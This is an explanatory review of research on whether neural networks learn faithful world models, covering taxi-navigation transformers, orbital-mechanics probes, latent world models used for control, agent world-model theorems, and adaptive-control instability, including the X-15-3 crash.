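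The probe in the original study had already read the taxi's position well, but decoding alone could not show whether the model uses that information. As Li and colleagues point out, a network can contain information that its later layers never use. Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited the internal state to see whether the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at one, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the internal state and added the other's. If the model uses this representation, it should then choose the move that would be right at the other intersection.

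It did so 93% of the time on 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. In a larger test, the edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, and in more than half of the scenes for 94.0%.

A map must also show which intersections the streets connect. To test this, the researchers put an intersection's direction into the model, supplied a legal move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. They also trained probes to predict where each legal move leads, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections they had not seen in training.

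The model also has a "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it left over 99% of moves legal but reduced the share of the longest trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%. The model's ability to make legal moves is therefore partly separate from its ability to reach a destination, and a test of one does not measure the other.

### How a good map produces illegal turns

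Beckmann and colleagues propose interference as the explanation. The network stores the directions for 4,516 intersections mostly within 244 of its 1,600 dimensions, so they have to overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. On average, an intersection's direction is about 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also produces a signal of about 67 for the neighbour, even without noise, which leaves a margin of 33. If the true signal falls to 50, the margin shrinks to about 17. Noise can then make the wrong intersection's signal the strongest, and the model promotes turns that are legal there rather than where the taxi is.

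Many of these confusions are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The model also uses the taxi's recent positions, which often lets it recover the right location before anything goes wrong.

The position signal weakens most in situations that are rare in the training data. The stress test repeats the ride generation used for the original map reconstruction, with the start and destination typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides. States in which the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the stress test, but 57% of the rides that left the street map did so in these states. Removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of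 failure.

In the detour test, with the same 75% rate of forced turns as before, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. A single forced turn did not noticeably disturb the position signal, but repeated ones kept pushing the taxi away from its destination and onto long, improbable routes where the signal was weak.

The low compression score also came from errors in long continuations rather than, as it first seemed, from a failure to recognize that two routes had reached the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146, the model's internal state gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

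Finally, they added the correct position to the internal state after every move. The share of stress-test rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but success in the detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. A faded position signal thus explains much of the stress-test result, but over a quarter of detour rides still failed.

### How much of the original finding survives

The new evidence overturns the claim that the random-walk model lacks a coherent map, but it does not make the model safer to follow. The model still fails on about a third of rides with heavy detours, and the accurate map inside the network does not help a passenger when the model directs the taxi onto a street that does not exist.

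The original conclusion also looks sound for the models trained on shortest paths. The table shows Beckmann and colleagues' results as percentages. The first column of figures is the share of intersections that they could decode at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes and model | Intersections decoded | Stress-test rides without illegal moves | Successful detour rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
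| Shortest paths, altered street lengths | 17.1 | 74.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walks | 99.6 | 91.5 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, narrower network | 99.7 | 96.7 | 77.5 |
| Random walks, narrower network, extra training objective | 99.9 | 97.3 | 78.5 |

The choice of training routes mattered most. Shortest-path routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks reach each intersection in many ways. But the models trained on random walks differ clearly in behaviour even though all have nearly perfect decoding scores, so the quality of a model's map does not predict how reliably the model uses it.

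The extra training objective in the last row comes from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). It trains the model so that its current latent state and the next move are enough to predict its next latent state, which is close to the condition for a faithful model. In the paper's experiments with random detours at the 75% rate, a standard transformer completed 85% of rides validly, and one trained with the new objective completed 95%. A model trained to predict several turns ahead did equally well on this measure. Better training can evidently remove many of the failures, though none of these models matched the true map on every test.

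### A test for Newton's laws

The dispute over orbits concerns a more ambitious hope, that a model trained to predict observations might discover the laws behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. This predicts a planet's position very well but does not explain it. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

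F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides, about which ellipses imply nothing.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it had not been trained on. To test whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed the *inductive bias probe*. A learning procedure's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some functions rather than others when many fit the data, as in underspecification. A model that has learned a system's true states should generalise in terms of those states when it learns something new.

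The procedure is easiest to follow for Othello, a board game in which the state is the arrangement of discs:

1. The researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They take 100 sequences of moves and give each one the label of the board it leads to.
3. They fine-tune the model on these examples, which means that they train it a little further, and record its predictions for other sequences.
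4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned models.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of sequences. Two sequences that lead to the same board should always get the same prediction, and two that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

Because the labels are random, a board missing from the examples has no correct answer. The test measures only whether the model generalises from board to board or in some other way.

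On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same prediction to the same board and 0.62 for separating different boards. It often merged boards with the same legal next moves. The taxi model contains a similar grouping, but it also has a separate direction for each intersection.

The Othello results also give a reason for caution about the probe. Without any training on games, the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play appeared to worsen its inductive bias. Yet the trained network was far better at learning which player has more discs, with 96% accuracy against 75%. Vafa and colleagues found that better probe scores went with better performance on such tasks across the models they tested, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97.

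### The wrong laws of gravity

For orbits, the state is the bodies' masses and their relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple numerical functions of this state and compared the transformer with an "oracle", a small model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

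They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded positions, and the predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment on the strength of the force, they applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

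F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When the researchers applied the same method to the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible for a model that had the right state.

An obvious objection to this experiment is that the force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, which the recorded positions cannot reveal because it has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so within each system the model only had to learn how force varies with distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its force predictions led to the formula F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

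### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer did not learn Newton's mechanics. They attribute the failure to its design, which they say left out three assumptions.

One is that nearby points in space are related. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of random starting numbers, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu and colleagues found that in the trained model, the best linear readout of position from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a model cannot compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

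With fewer bins, the model needs less data to learn an equally good map. In experiments on simple waves, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data. The model can instead be given the coordinates as continuous numbers, but then small errors grow quickly in a rollout and can send the predicted planet into the sun. The missing assumption here is stability, which means the model must be able to correct for errors in its own earlier predictions. Liu and colleagues trained the model to do this by adding random noise to the past positions. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins.

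Even so, the improved model did not learn Newton's mechanics. It still lacked the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives a planet's next position approximately as

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GMΔt² r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the position measured from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Two positions are enough, and earlier ones add nothing.

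Liu and colleagues varied the *context length*, the number of past positions that the model receives. With a context of 2, probes could read the gravitational force from the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The network fits an ellipse to a long history and continues the curve, as Kepler might have done, but has to use forces when it receives only two points.

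The models with long contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. A developer who selected the model with the lowest prediction error would therefore choose the ellipse-fitting (Keplerian) model over the force-based (Newtonian) one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only force-based models would work in situations radically unlike the training data, but they did not test this.

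The evidence from Liu and colleagues has other limits. They set GM to 1 in every simulation, so the force on a unit mass depended on position alone. A network that correctly predicts the next position from the last two has more or less computed that force already, because the equation above contains little else. Li and colleagues consider an internal model less interesting if the task practically requires it, and that concern applies here. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the force representation to see whether predictions changed, or run the inductive bias probe on their new models. They convincingly explain why the original model was a poor candidate for learning Newton's law, but they have not shown that their own models would apply the law to a new task.

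Another reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), argues that fine-tuning destroys the physical knowledge it is supposed to measure. In a repeat of the solar system experiment, fine-tuning gave erratic force predictions, while a probe that left the network unchanged gave predictions that correlated above 0.85 with the true forces on planets where fine-tuning had failed. For Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. If this is right, fine-tuning is partly responsible for the wrong force laws. They would still matter to anyone who plans to adapt a model by fine-tuning it, because it would do the same damage.

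### What probes, interventions and behaviour can establish

A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but the network may not have produced it. Li and colleagues note that a few successive readings of one variable can be enough to reconstruct the full state of a system, so the information may already have been in the input. Running the same probe on an untrained network helps to check this. Beckmann and colleagues could read an intersection's latitude from the trained taxi model with an R² of 0.99, but they also got 0.53 from an untrained network.

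Editing the internal state, as in the experiment that moved the taxi, can show that the network uses the information. A failed edit is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or direction. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the same network using directions from a trained probe instead of averages, the success rate never rose above 59%. Even a successful edit shows only what happens in the situations tested. The taxi in these scenes was always one move from its destination, while most of the illegal moves happened far from the destination.

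Of the three kinds of test, only behavioural tests measure what a user will experience, but they reveal little about the cause. As Li and colleagues point out, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list without having anything that deserves to be called a model of the game. The taxi model is the opposite case, because it has a good map but produces bad routes. The inductive bias probe is also a behavioural test, but it measures how a model learns rather than what it already does, so its results depend on how the researchers fine-tune the model.

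The detour results should carry more weight than the decoded map in deciding whether to put a system on the road. The internal evidence is more useful for repairing the system and deciding where else to test it. The detour results alone would suggest that the danger lies in unexpected turns, but the position signal suggests that it lies in long trips to distant destinations, even without a forced detour.

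All of these experiments relied on a complete description of the true states. Vafa and colleagues needed the street map to decide which routes ended in the same place, and Liu and colleagues had to know about forces and ellipses to look for them. No such description exists for a busy road or a hospital ward, so researchers can use these methods to look for variables they already consider important, but not to find ones they have overlooked.

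## Do world models used for control get the dynamics right?

The taxi and planet models only continued sequences. A world model used for control also has to predict the results of actions the controller is evaluating, including bad ones. If the environment is a simulator, researchers can check these predictions by running the same actions in it. Such tests show that a controller can perform very well even when its model predicts poorly.

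### How a controller uses a world model

In *model-predictive control*, a planner uses both the encoder and the dynamics model of a latent world model at every step. It encodes the current observation, proposes many action sequences, and computes a rollout for each. It then scores the predicted outcomes, carries out the start of the best sequence, takes a new observation, and plans again.

The planner replaces its old predictions after each new observation, so only model errors within the *planning horizon*, the number of steps it looks ahead, affect a decision. Some controllers shorten this horizon with a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the controller will collect from a given latent state onwards. A planner that looks three steps ahead and then uses a good value function does not need an accurate forecast of step 30.

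### How small errors compound

After the first step, a rollout starts each prediction from a predicted state rather than a real one. Suppose the model's error over one step from a real state is at most ε. Suppose also that when two starting states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions for them under the same action are at most Ld apart. If a rollout is wrong by e after some number of steps, the next prediction is wrong by at most Le + ε, where Le comes from the wrong starting point and ε from the step itself. Adding this up over k steps gives

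error after k steps ≤ ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this kind, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version.

With a one-step error of 1 cm and L = 1.1, the bound after 30 steps is about 1.6 m. With L = 1.2 it is nearly 12 m, but with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10 cm. The growth factor L depends largely on the system. Two pendulums balanced upright at slightly different angles soon move far apart, whereas two that hang down with some friction both come to rest at the bottom. The formula gives a worst case, and real errors can partly cancel.

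### Three world models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how close three kinds of world model come to being faithful. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict reward while also training a policy. TD-MPC2 learns to predict latent states, reward and value without reconstructing observations, and its planner looks three steps ahead. LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns only to predict the next latent state from recorded episodes, without reconstruction or reward, and the researchers add a planner afterwards.

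The researchers deliberately chose easy tasks. In Pendulum, the controller swings a hanging pole upright and balances it. CartPole is similar, but the pole stands on a cart and the controller can only push the cart. In Reacher, the controller moves the tip of a two-link arm to a target. The researchers trained each model on camera images and, separately, on the true physical state, including velocities, with four random seeds for each.

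To measure prediction, they introduced *latent rollout consistency* (LRC). They encoded the start of an episode, gave the model the recorded actions, and compared its predicted latent state after H steps with the encoding of what really happened. The score is an R² across 1,000 episodes, so 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. A model can score well by encoding very little, so they also trained probes to read the physical state from the latent state.

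The table gives some of the CartPole results, where the maximum reward is about 1,000. In the last two rows, the model received a single image and the true velocities.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps (%) | LRC, 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
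| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were fairly good or nearly worthless. LeWM predicted well from an image and velocities but failed at the task.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write in their abstract that none of the models "solves the task by actually faithfully modeling the dynamics". This fits the models trained on images, but their own figures contradict it for models that receive the true state, unless faithfulness means an exact match. LeWM's predictions from the true state were almost perfect, and it has no policy or value function, so it could only have earned its reward by planning with its learned dynamics.

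### How a controller succeeds with a poor model

To find out where TD-MPC2's reward came from, researchers removed its reward, value and policy components and planned with its dynamics alone. With a long enough planning horizon, the version trained on true states still scored about 900 on both Pendulum and CartPole. The version trained on images reached only about 550 and 400, so in the complete system the other components had made up for its inaccurate dynamics. It still did well on Reacher, because planning one step ahead is enough to solve that task.

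The researchers first measured LRC on episodes with random actions, which a trained controller would rarely encounter. When they repeated the measurements on each model's own episodes, LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWM on Reacher with images.

They also tested a much larger TD-MPC2 model, with 317 million parameters, that had learned 30 tasks. Across these tasks, the correlation between reward and 30-step LRC was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. The model received true states instead of images, so the difficulty of working from images cannot be the only cause of poor prediction. Because the correlation compares different tasks, it does not show whether better predictions would raise the reward on any one of them.

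Low LRC does not always mean the dynamics are wrong, either. In another experiment, the researchers gave a planner the exact CartPole simulator and added noise only to the encoder. LRC collapsed because the rollout amplified the small initial errors, yet the reward could stay high. When they added the noise to the dynamics instead, the reward fell along with LRC.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence that all latent world models fail in this way. That description is fair for a study of three simple, deterministic environments, and a counterexample is enough to undermine the assumption. A high reward is a reason to trust a controller on the task it was tested on, but not to trust the model's forecasts when checking whether a plan is safe or giving the controller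 a new goal.

### Why images make prediction harder

A single image of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging, and the probes were correspondingly less accurate for velocities than for positions. Relative to a control probe trained on shuffled labels, their errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity errors were consistently larger for models trained on images, and errors also grew at high speeds.

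The researchers then gave the image models the true velocities at the start of each rollout. On CartPole, this raised TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because only one part of that model receives the velocities. LeWM's reward rose from 151 to 178, far below the 757 it reached from the true state.

The braking model's input lacked relevant variables, but training can also fail to find variables that are in the input. In a further test, the researchers passed the true state through a fixed function that scrambled the numbers but lost no information. LeWM solved CartPole with one layer of scrambling but failed with two.

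The same research group has since reduced the problem considerably. *world2vec* describes models that learn from rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of single steps, so that training penalises compounding errors directly. They also predict how fast the latent state changes rather than the next state. With image inputs, their LRC over one second averaged 96–98%, compared with 37–51% for similar models trained on single steps. The better of two versions scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher. On Reacher, the best world2vec model reached 86% of goals that were 25 steps away and 80% of those 200 steps away, while LeWM reached 82% and 53%.

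CartPole from images remained unsolved, with a reward of at most 232. One world2vec model had an LRC of 89% on this task, but a probe could recover the physical state from its latent states with an R² of only 39%. The model predicted its own latent states well, but those states seem to have left out much of the physical information that mattered.

### When competence requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) appears to suggest otherwise. It proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover that model.

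The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent observes the full state, and its policy takes a goal as input and always gives the same action in the same circumstances. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the policy. Then

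|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by having the agent choose between goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability P. The researcher offers the agent two goals: the door should open at most k times in 100 presses, or it should open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If P is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The researcher can work out P from the value of k at which the agent switches.

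For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The allowed error is larger for rare events, relative to their probability. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, it is 0.02, so the agent may treat a 1-in-100 event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent does not have to learn every low-probability transition. This is a serious gap for safety, since the slippery road in the braking example was also a 1% event.

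*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. It extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered models that were accurate on average from agents that failed completely at some goals.

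The demand for competence at every goal is harder to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that a suboptimal, deterministic agent that bases its actions only on the current state and the goal cannot keep δ below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get longer. They propose certifying one transition at a time instead. An agent might then have a certified model of the steps its task depends on and a poor model of everything else. But their procedure needs the true transition probability as an input, so it suits a simulator better than an unfamiliar environment.

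### Why success on one task is not enough

An agent that has only learned to balance a pole does not meet the conditions of the theorem, because it has shown competence at only one goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to explain the problem. If the agent earns a reward only at the exit, the value of each square depends only on its distance from the exit. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so we cannot tell from the agent's values which of them a move leads to, and many different mazes would produce the same values.

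More goals remove this ambiguity, because two squares equally far from one exit are usually at different distances from another. Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate model of Reacher from the values of an agent trained on just four goals. All four goals concerned positions, but a policy trained inside the recovered model could also reach chosen velocities almost optimally. In some deterministic environments, a single goal is enough if it gives every state a different value.

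Letcher and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of the model recovered from it. They reconstructed the dynamics implied by the agent's values, while Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who found a correlation of −0.11 across 30 tasks, tested the component that makes explicit predictions. Both results can hold, because an agent's value function could contain good information about its environment even if its dynamics model is poor. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it, so their theorem gives no assurance to an engineer who relies on the explicit predictions to check a plan.

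Training on a single task can teach a model to ignore actions. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on expert recordings of Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block into position. The expert always moves towards the block when far from it, so a model can predict the next state without using the action. The models were then tested on a new task, moving around while avoiding the block. They did badly, because although each state and each action was familiar, the combinations were rare in the recordings. Models that received the true state also got worse on new goals, so poor vision was not the whole explanation.

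The problem also occurs in models trained on many tasks. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 tasks and found that it too sometimes ignored actions. It also redrew unfamiliar mazes with the walls of familiar ones and predicted impossible events, such as a ball reappearing in play after a point in the video game Pong. The videos it generated looked plausible throughout. These failures occurred mostly in situations with little training data.

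### Telling learned dynamics from memorised trajectories

A model can also predict well by finding a similar episode in its training data and repeating what happened next. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) introduces a test for this called Anchored Recovery Certification. Francisco, Deng and colleagues trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on the pendulum task, in seven settings with five seeds each, and scored the predicted trajectories on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as accurate as predicting no motion.

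The true simulator sets the top of the scale, and the minimum a model has to beat is the best score from four simple alternatives: two programs that look up the most similar recorded state, an untrained network, and a prediction of no motion. In the standard setting, the trained models scored 0.58 over 10 steps, compared with 0.28 for the best lookup program. After correction for multiple comparisons, the trained models were significantly better than the minimum in six of the seven settings at 10 steps, but in only two at 5 steps, where looking up a similar state works quite well. At 25 steps they had no significant advantage in any setting, and the standard models did no better than a prediction of no motion.

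The 10-step result is evidence against pure memorisation, but it does not prove that the models had learned the pendulum's physics. A simulator with substantially altered gravity, damping and control strength scored about 0.59. The score also ignores timing, so a model that predicts the right path at the wrong speed can still score well.

Francisco and colleagues changed part of TD-MPC2's internal state and compared the effect on its predictions with the effect of the corresponding change in the simulator. On their error scale, a model that did not respond at all would score 1. The trained models averaged between 1.3 and 1.6 after 10 steps, depending on the setting, and up to 2.3 after 25 steps, so their responses were less accurate than no response. The researchers used pendulum speeds beyond the usual range of the training data and assumed that a linear function can translate the model's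 latent states into observations. If TD-MPC2 represents the physics in a more complicated way, the test would understate what it has learned.

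## How can dynamics left out of a model destabilise the system it controls?

Controllers in the simulated tasks could often cope with poor predictions because they took new observations and corrected their course. But corrections can destabilise a real system that responds more slowly than the model. They take effect too late, so a controller that works perfectly on its model can drive the real system into growing oscillations. Engineers knew about this problem long before they used neural networks for control. They call its cause *unmodelled dynamics*, meaning behaviour of the real system over time that the model leaves out.

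### Feedback, gain and phase lag

Someone who adjusts a shower by feel is using feedback, because each turn of the tap depends on the temperature that earlier turns produced. If hot water takes several seconds to arrive, an impatient person keeps turning the tap up, gets scalded, and then turns it too far down. The temperature eventually settles if the turns are small, but swings more and more widely if they are large.

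Engineers describe a feedback loop with two quantities that depend on the frequency of the input's oscillation. The *gain* is the size of the output's oscillation divided by the size of the input's. The *phase lag* is how far the output runs behind the input, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. At a lag of 180 degrees, the output is lowest when the input is highest, so a correction meant to oppose an oscillation reinforces it. If the gain around the whole loop is above one at the frequency where this happens, the oscillation grows on each pass.

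### The Rohrs counterexample

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own parameters while it runs. In the late 1970s, researchers proved that several such controllers were stable, provided the designer's model had the right structure. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed that these controllers can become unstable when the model leaves out some of the system's dynamics.

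In their example, the designer assumes that the input u and output y obey dy/dt = −y + 2u, which engineers write as 2/(s+1). The real system also has the factor 229/(s²+30s+229), a fast extra response that a motor might add. To find the effect of either part at frequency ω, we replace s with iω, where i is the square root of −1. The size of the resulting complex number is the gain, and its angle gives the phase lag. The table shows the lags in degrees.

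| Frequency (rad/s) | Assumed part | Omitted part | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 8 | 82.9 | 55.5 | 138.4 |
| 16.1 | 86.4 | 93.6 | 180.0 |

The omitted part changes the gain by only 0.4% at 1 rad/s, or about one cycle every six seconds, so an engineer who tested the system with slow inputs could easily miss it.

A controller with fixed parameters can use the law u = kr − Ky, where r is the command and y is the system's output. According to the assumed model, the system is stable for every positive feedback gain K, and k = 1.5 and K = 1 give exactly the response the designer wants. The real system becomes unstable when K reaches about 17, because its own gain at 16.1 rad/s is about 1/17, so it remains stable with K fixed at 1.

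The adaptive controller has to find k and K itself. It compares the output with a reference output y_m, which shows the desired response and obeys dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. With the error e = y_m − y, it adjusts the parameters by the rules

dk/dt = re and dK/dt = −ye.

This makes sense for slow commands. If the command is positive and the output is too low, k rises and so does the output. But at 16.1 rad/s the output moves in the opposite direction to the command. A higher k then pushes the output further the wrong way, so the error grows and k rises faster.

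Rohrs and colleagues simulated this instability with the command signal 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The controller's parameters and the output's oscillation grew steadily until the gain around the adaptation loop exceeded one, and then the system became violently unstable. When it did, the parameters were still well inside the range that a linear approximation predicted to be safe.

With the command 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t, the system remained stable, although the oscillation was slightly larger. Rohrs and colleagues explain that the lag at this frequency, 133 degrees with the initial feedback, is too small for the error to reinforce itself in the same way. A short calculation supports this. At 8 rad/s, the real output can match the reference oscillation exactly with k ≈ 1.3 and K ≈ 5.1, which keep the system stable, whereas no stable setting can match it at 16.1 rad/s.

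A designer can avoid commands at dangerous frequencies but cannot choose the disturbances. In another simulation, the command was constant and an oscillation of size 0.5 at 8 rad/s disturbed the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but K kept rising until the system became unstable. This continued rise in K is called *parameter drift*. It happens because the disturbance appears in the measured output and, with the opposite sign, in the error, so −ye contains the square of the disturbance, which is never negative. K therefore keeps rising on average.

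Drift also occurred with a constant disturbance and with every oscillation frequency the researchers tried. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time to failure but does not prevent it. A short test with small disturbances would not reveal the instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence.

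### The small-gain condition

How much can a model omit before a controller based on it becomes dangerous? The *small-gain condition* gives a cautious answer. It treats the real system as two connected parts: the nominal loop, which consists of the controller and its model, and the model error. If both parts are stable on their own, the whole is stable when

(gain of the nominal loop) × (gain of the model error) < 1.

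If this product is q, a disturbance of size 1 returns with size at most q after one pass, at most q² after two, and so on. When q is below one, these contributions, including the original disturbance, add up to at most 1/(1 − q), so the disturbance cannot grow without limit. The condition ignores phase and assumes that all the contributions reinforce each other, so a system that fails it may still be stable.

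For the fixed controller, the real system equals the assumed model multiplied by 1 + Δ, where Δ is the relative error. The gain of Δ never exceeds 1.16. With K = 1, the gain of the nominal loop never exceeds 0.67, so the product of the two gains is at most 0.77. Because this is below 1, the system is stable. Multiplying the maximum gains in this way proves stability for any K up to about 3.2. Multiplying the gains at each frequency instead raises this limit to about 17.0, almost exactly the true limit.

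The designer needs an upper bound on the error's gain at every frequency, including frequencies that no test has covered, but does not need to know the error itself. The equation dy/dt = −y + 2u does not provide this bound. The same requirement applies to controllers that use neural networks. According to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), the guarantee is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", so if the bound holds only with a certain probability, the guarantee does too.

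The condition also helps explain why adaptation was so fragile. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adaptation rules they studied have infinite gain, because a small but persistent error can change the parameters without limit. The product of an infinite gain and any model error, however small, is not below one, so the condition cannot guarantee stability.

### The X-15-3 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. This controller raised its gains until oscillations appeared at frequencies where engineers expected instability, then lowered the gains. This always kept the aircraft close to the limit of stability, so it responded quickly over a huge range of speeds and altitudes. Pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the other two.

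On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 crashed, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the sequence of events, much of it based on Adams's radio conversation with the ground. At about 26 km, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control, and Adams switched to backup systems. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 81 km, the aircraft pointed 15 degrees to the right of its course. The drift continued, and the aircraft entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at about 36 km, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96 adaptive controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented further recovery, and the aircraft broke up at about 20 km.

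To find out how this could have happened, Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden loss of effectiveness in one of the control surfaces on the wings, and assumed the loss was 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted, paused at about 15 degrees, went into a spin and developed the controller oscillation. But its wings did not rock excessively, and it never recovered from the spin, probably because the simulation did not include the pilot's recovery techniques.

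They argue that the failure changed the aircraft so much that it no longer resembled the model used to design the controller, and that adjusting the gains could not compensate. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), by the same researchers, presents this as how the interaction "might have led" to the crash. If they are right, the mismatch came mainly from a sudden change in the aircraft, whereas the dynamics omitted in the Rohrs example were there from the start.

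Other accounts give more weight to the pilot's situation. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that electrical, flight-control and instrument failures substantially affected Adams's decisions, and also blame the design of the pilot-machine interface. The accident board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The crash is therefore good evidence that an adaptive controller can obstruct a recovery, but weaker evidence that unmodelled dynamics caused the whole accident.

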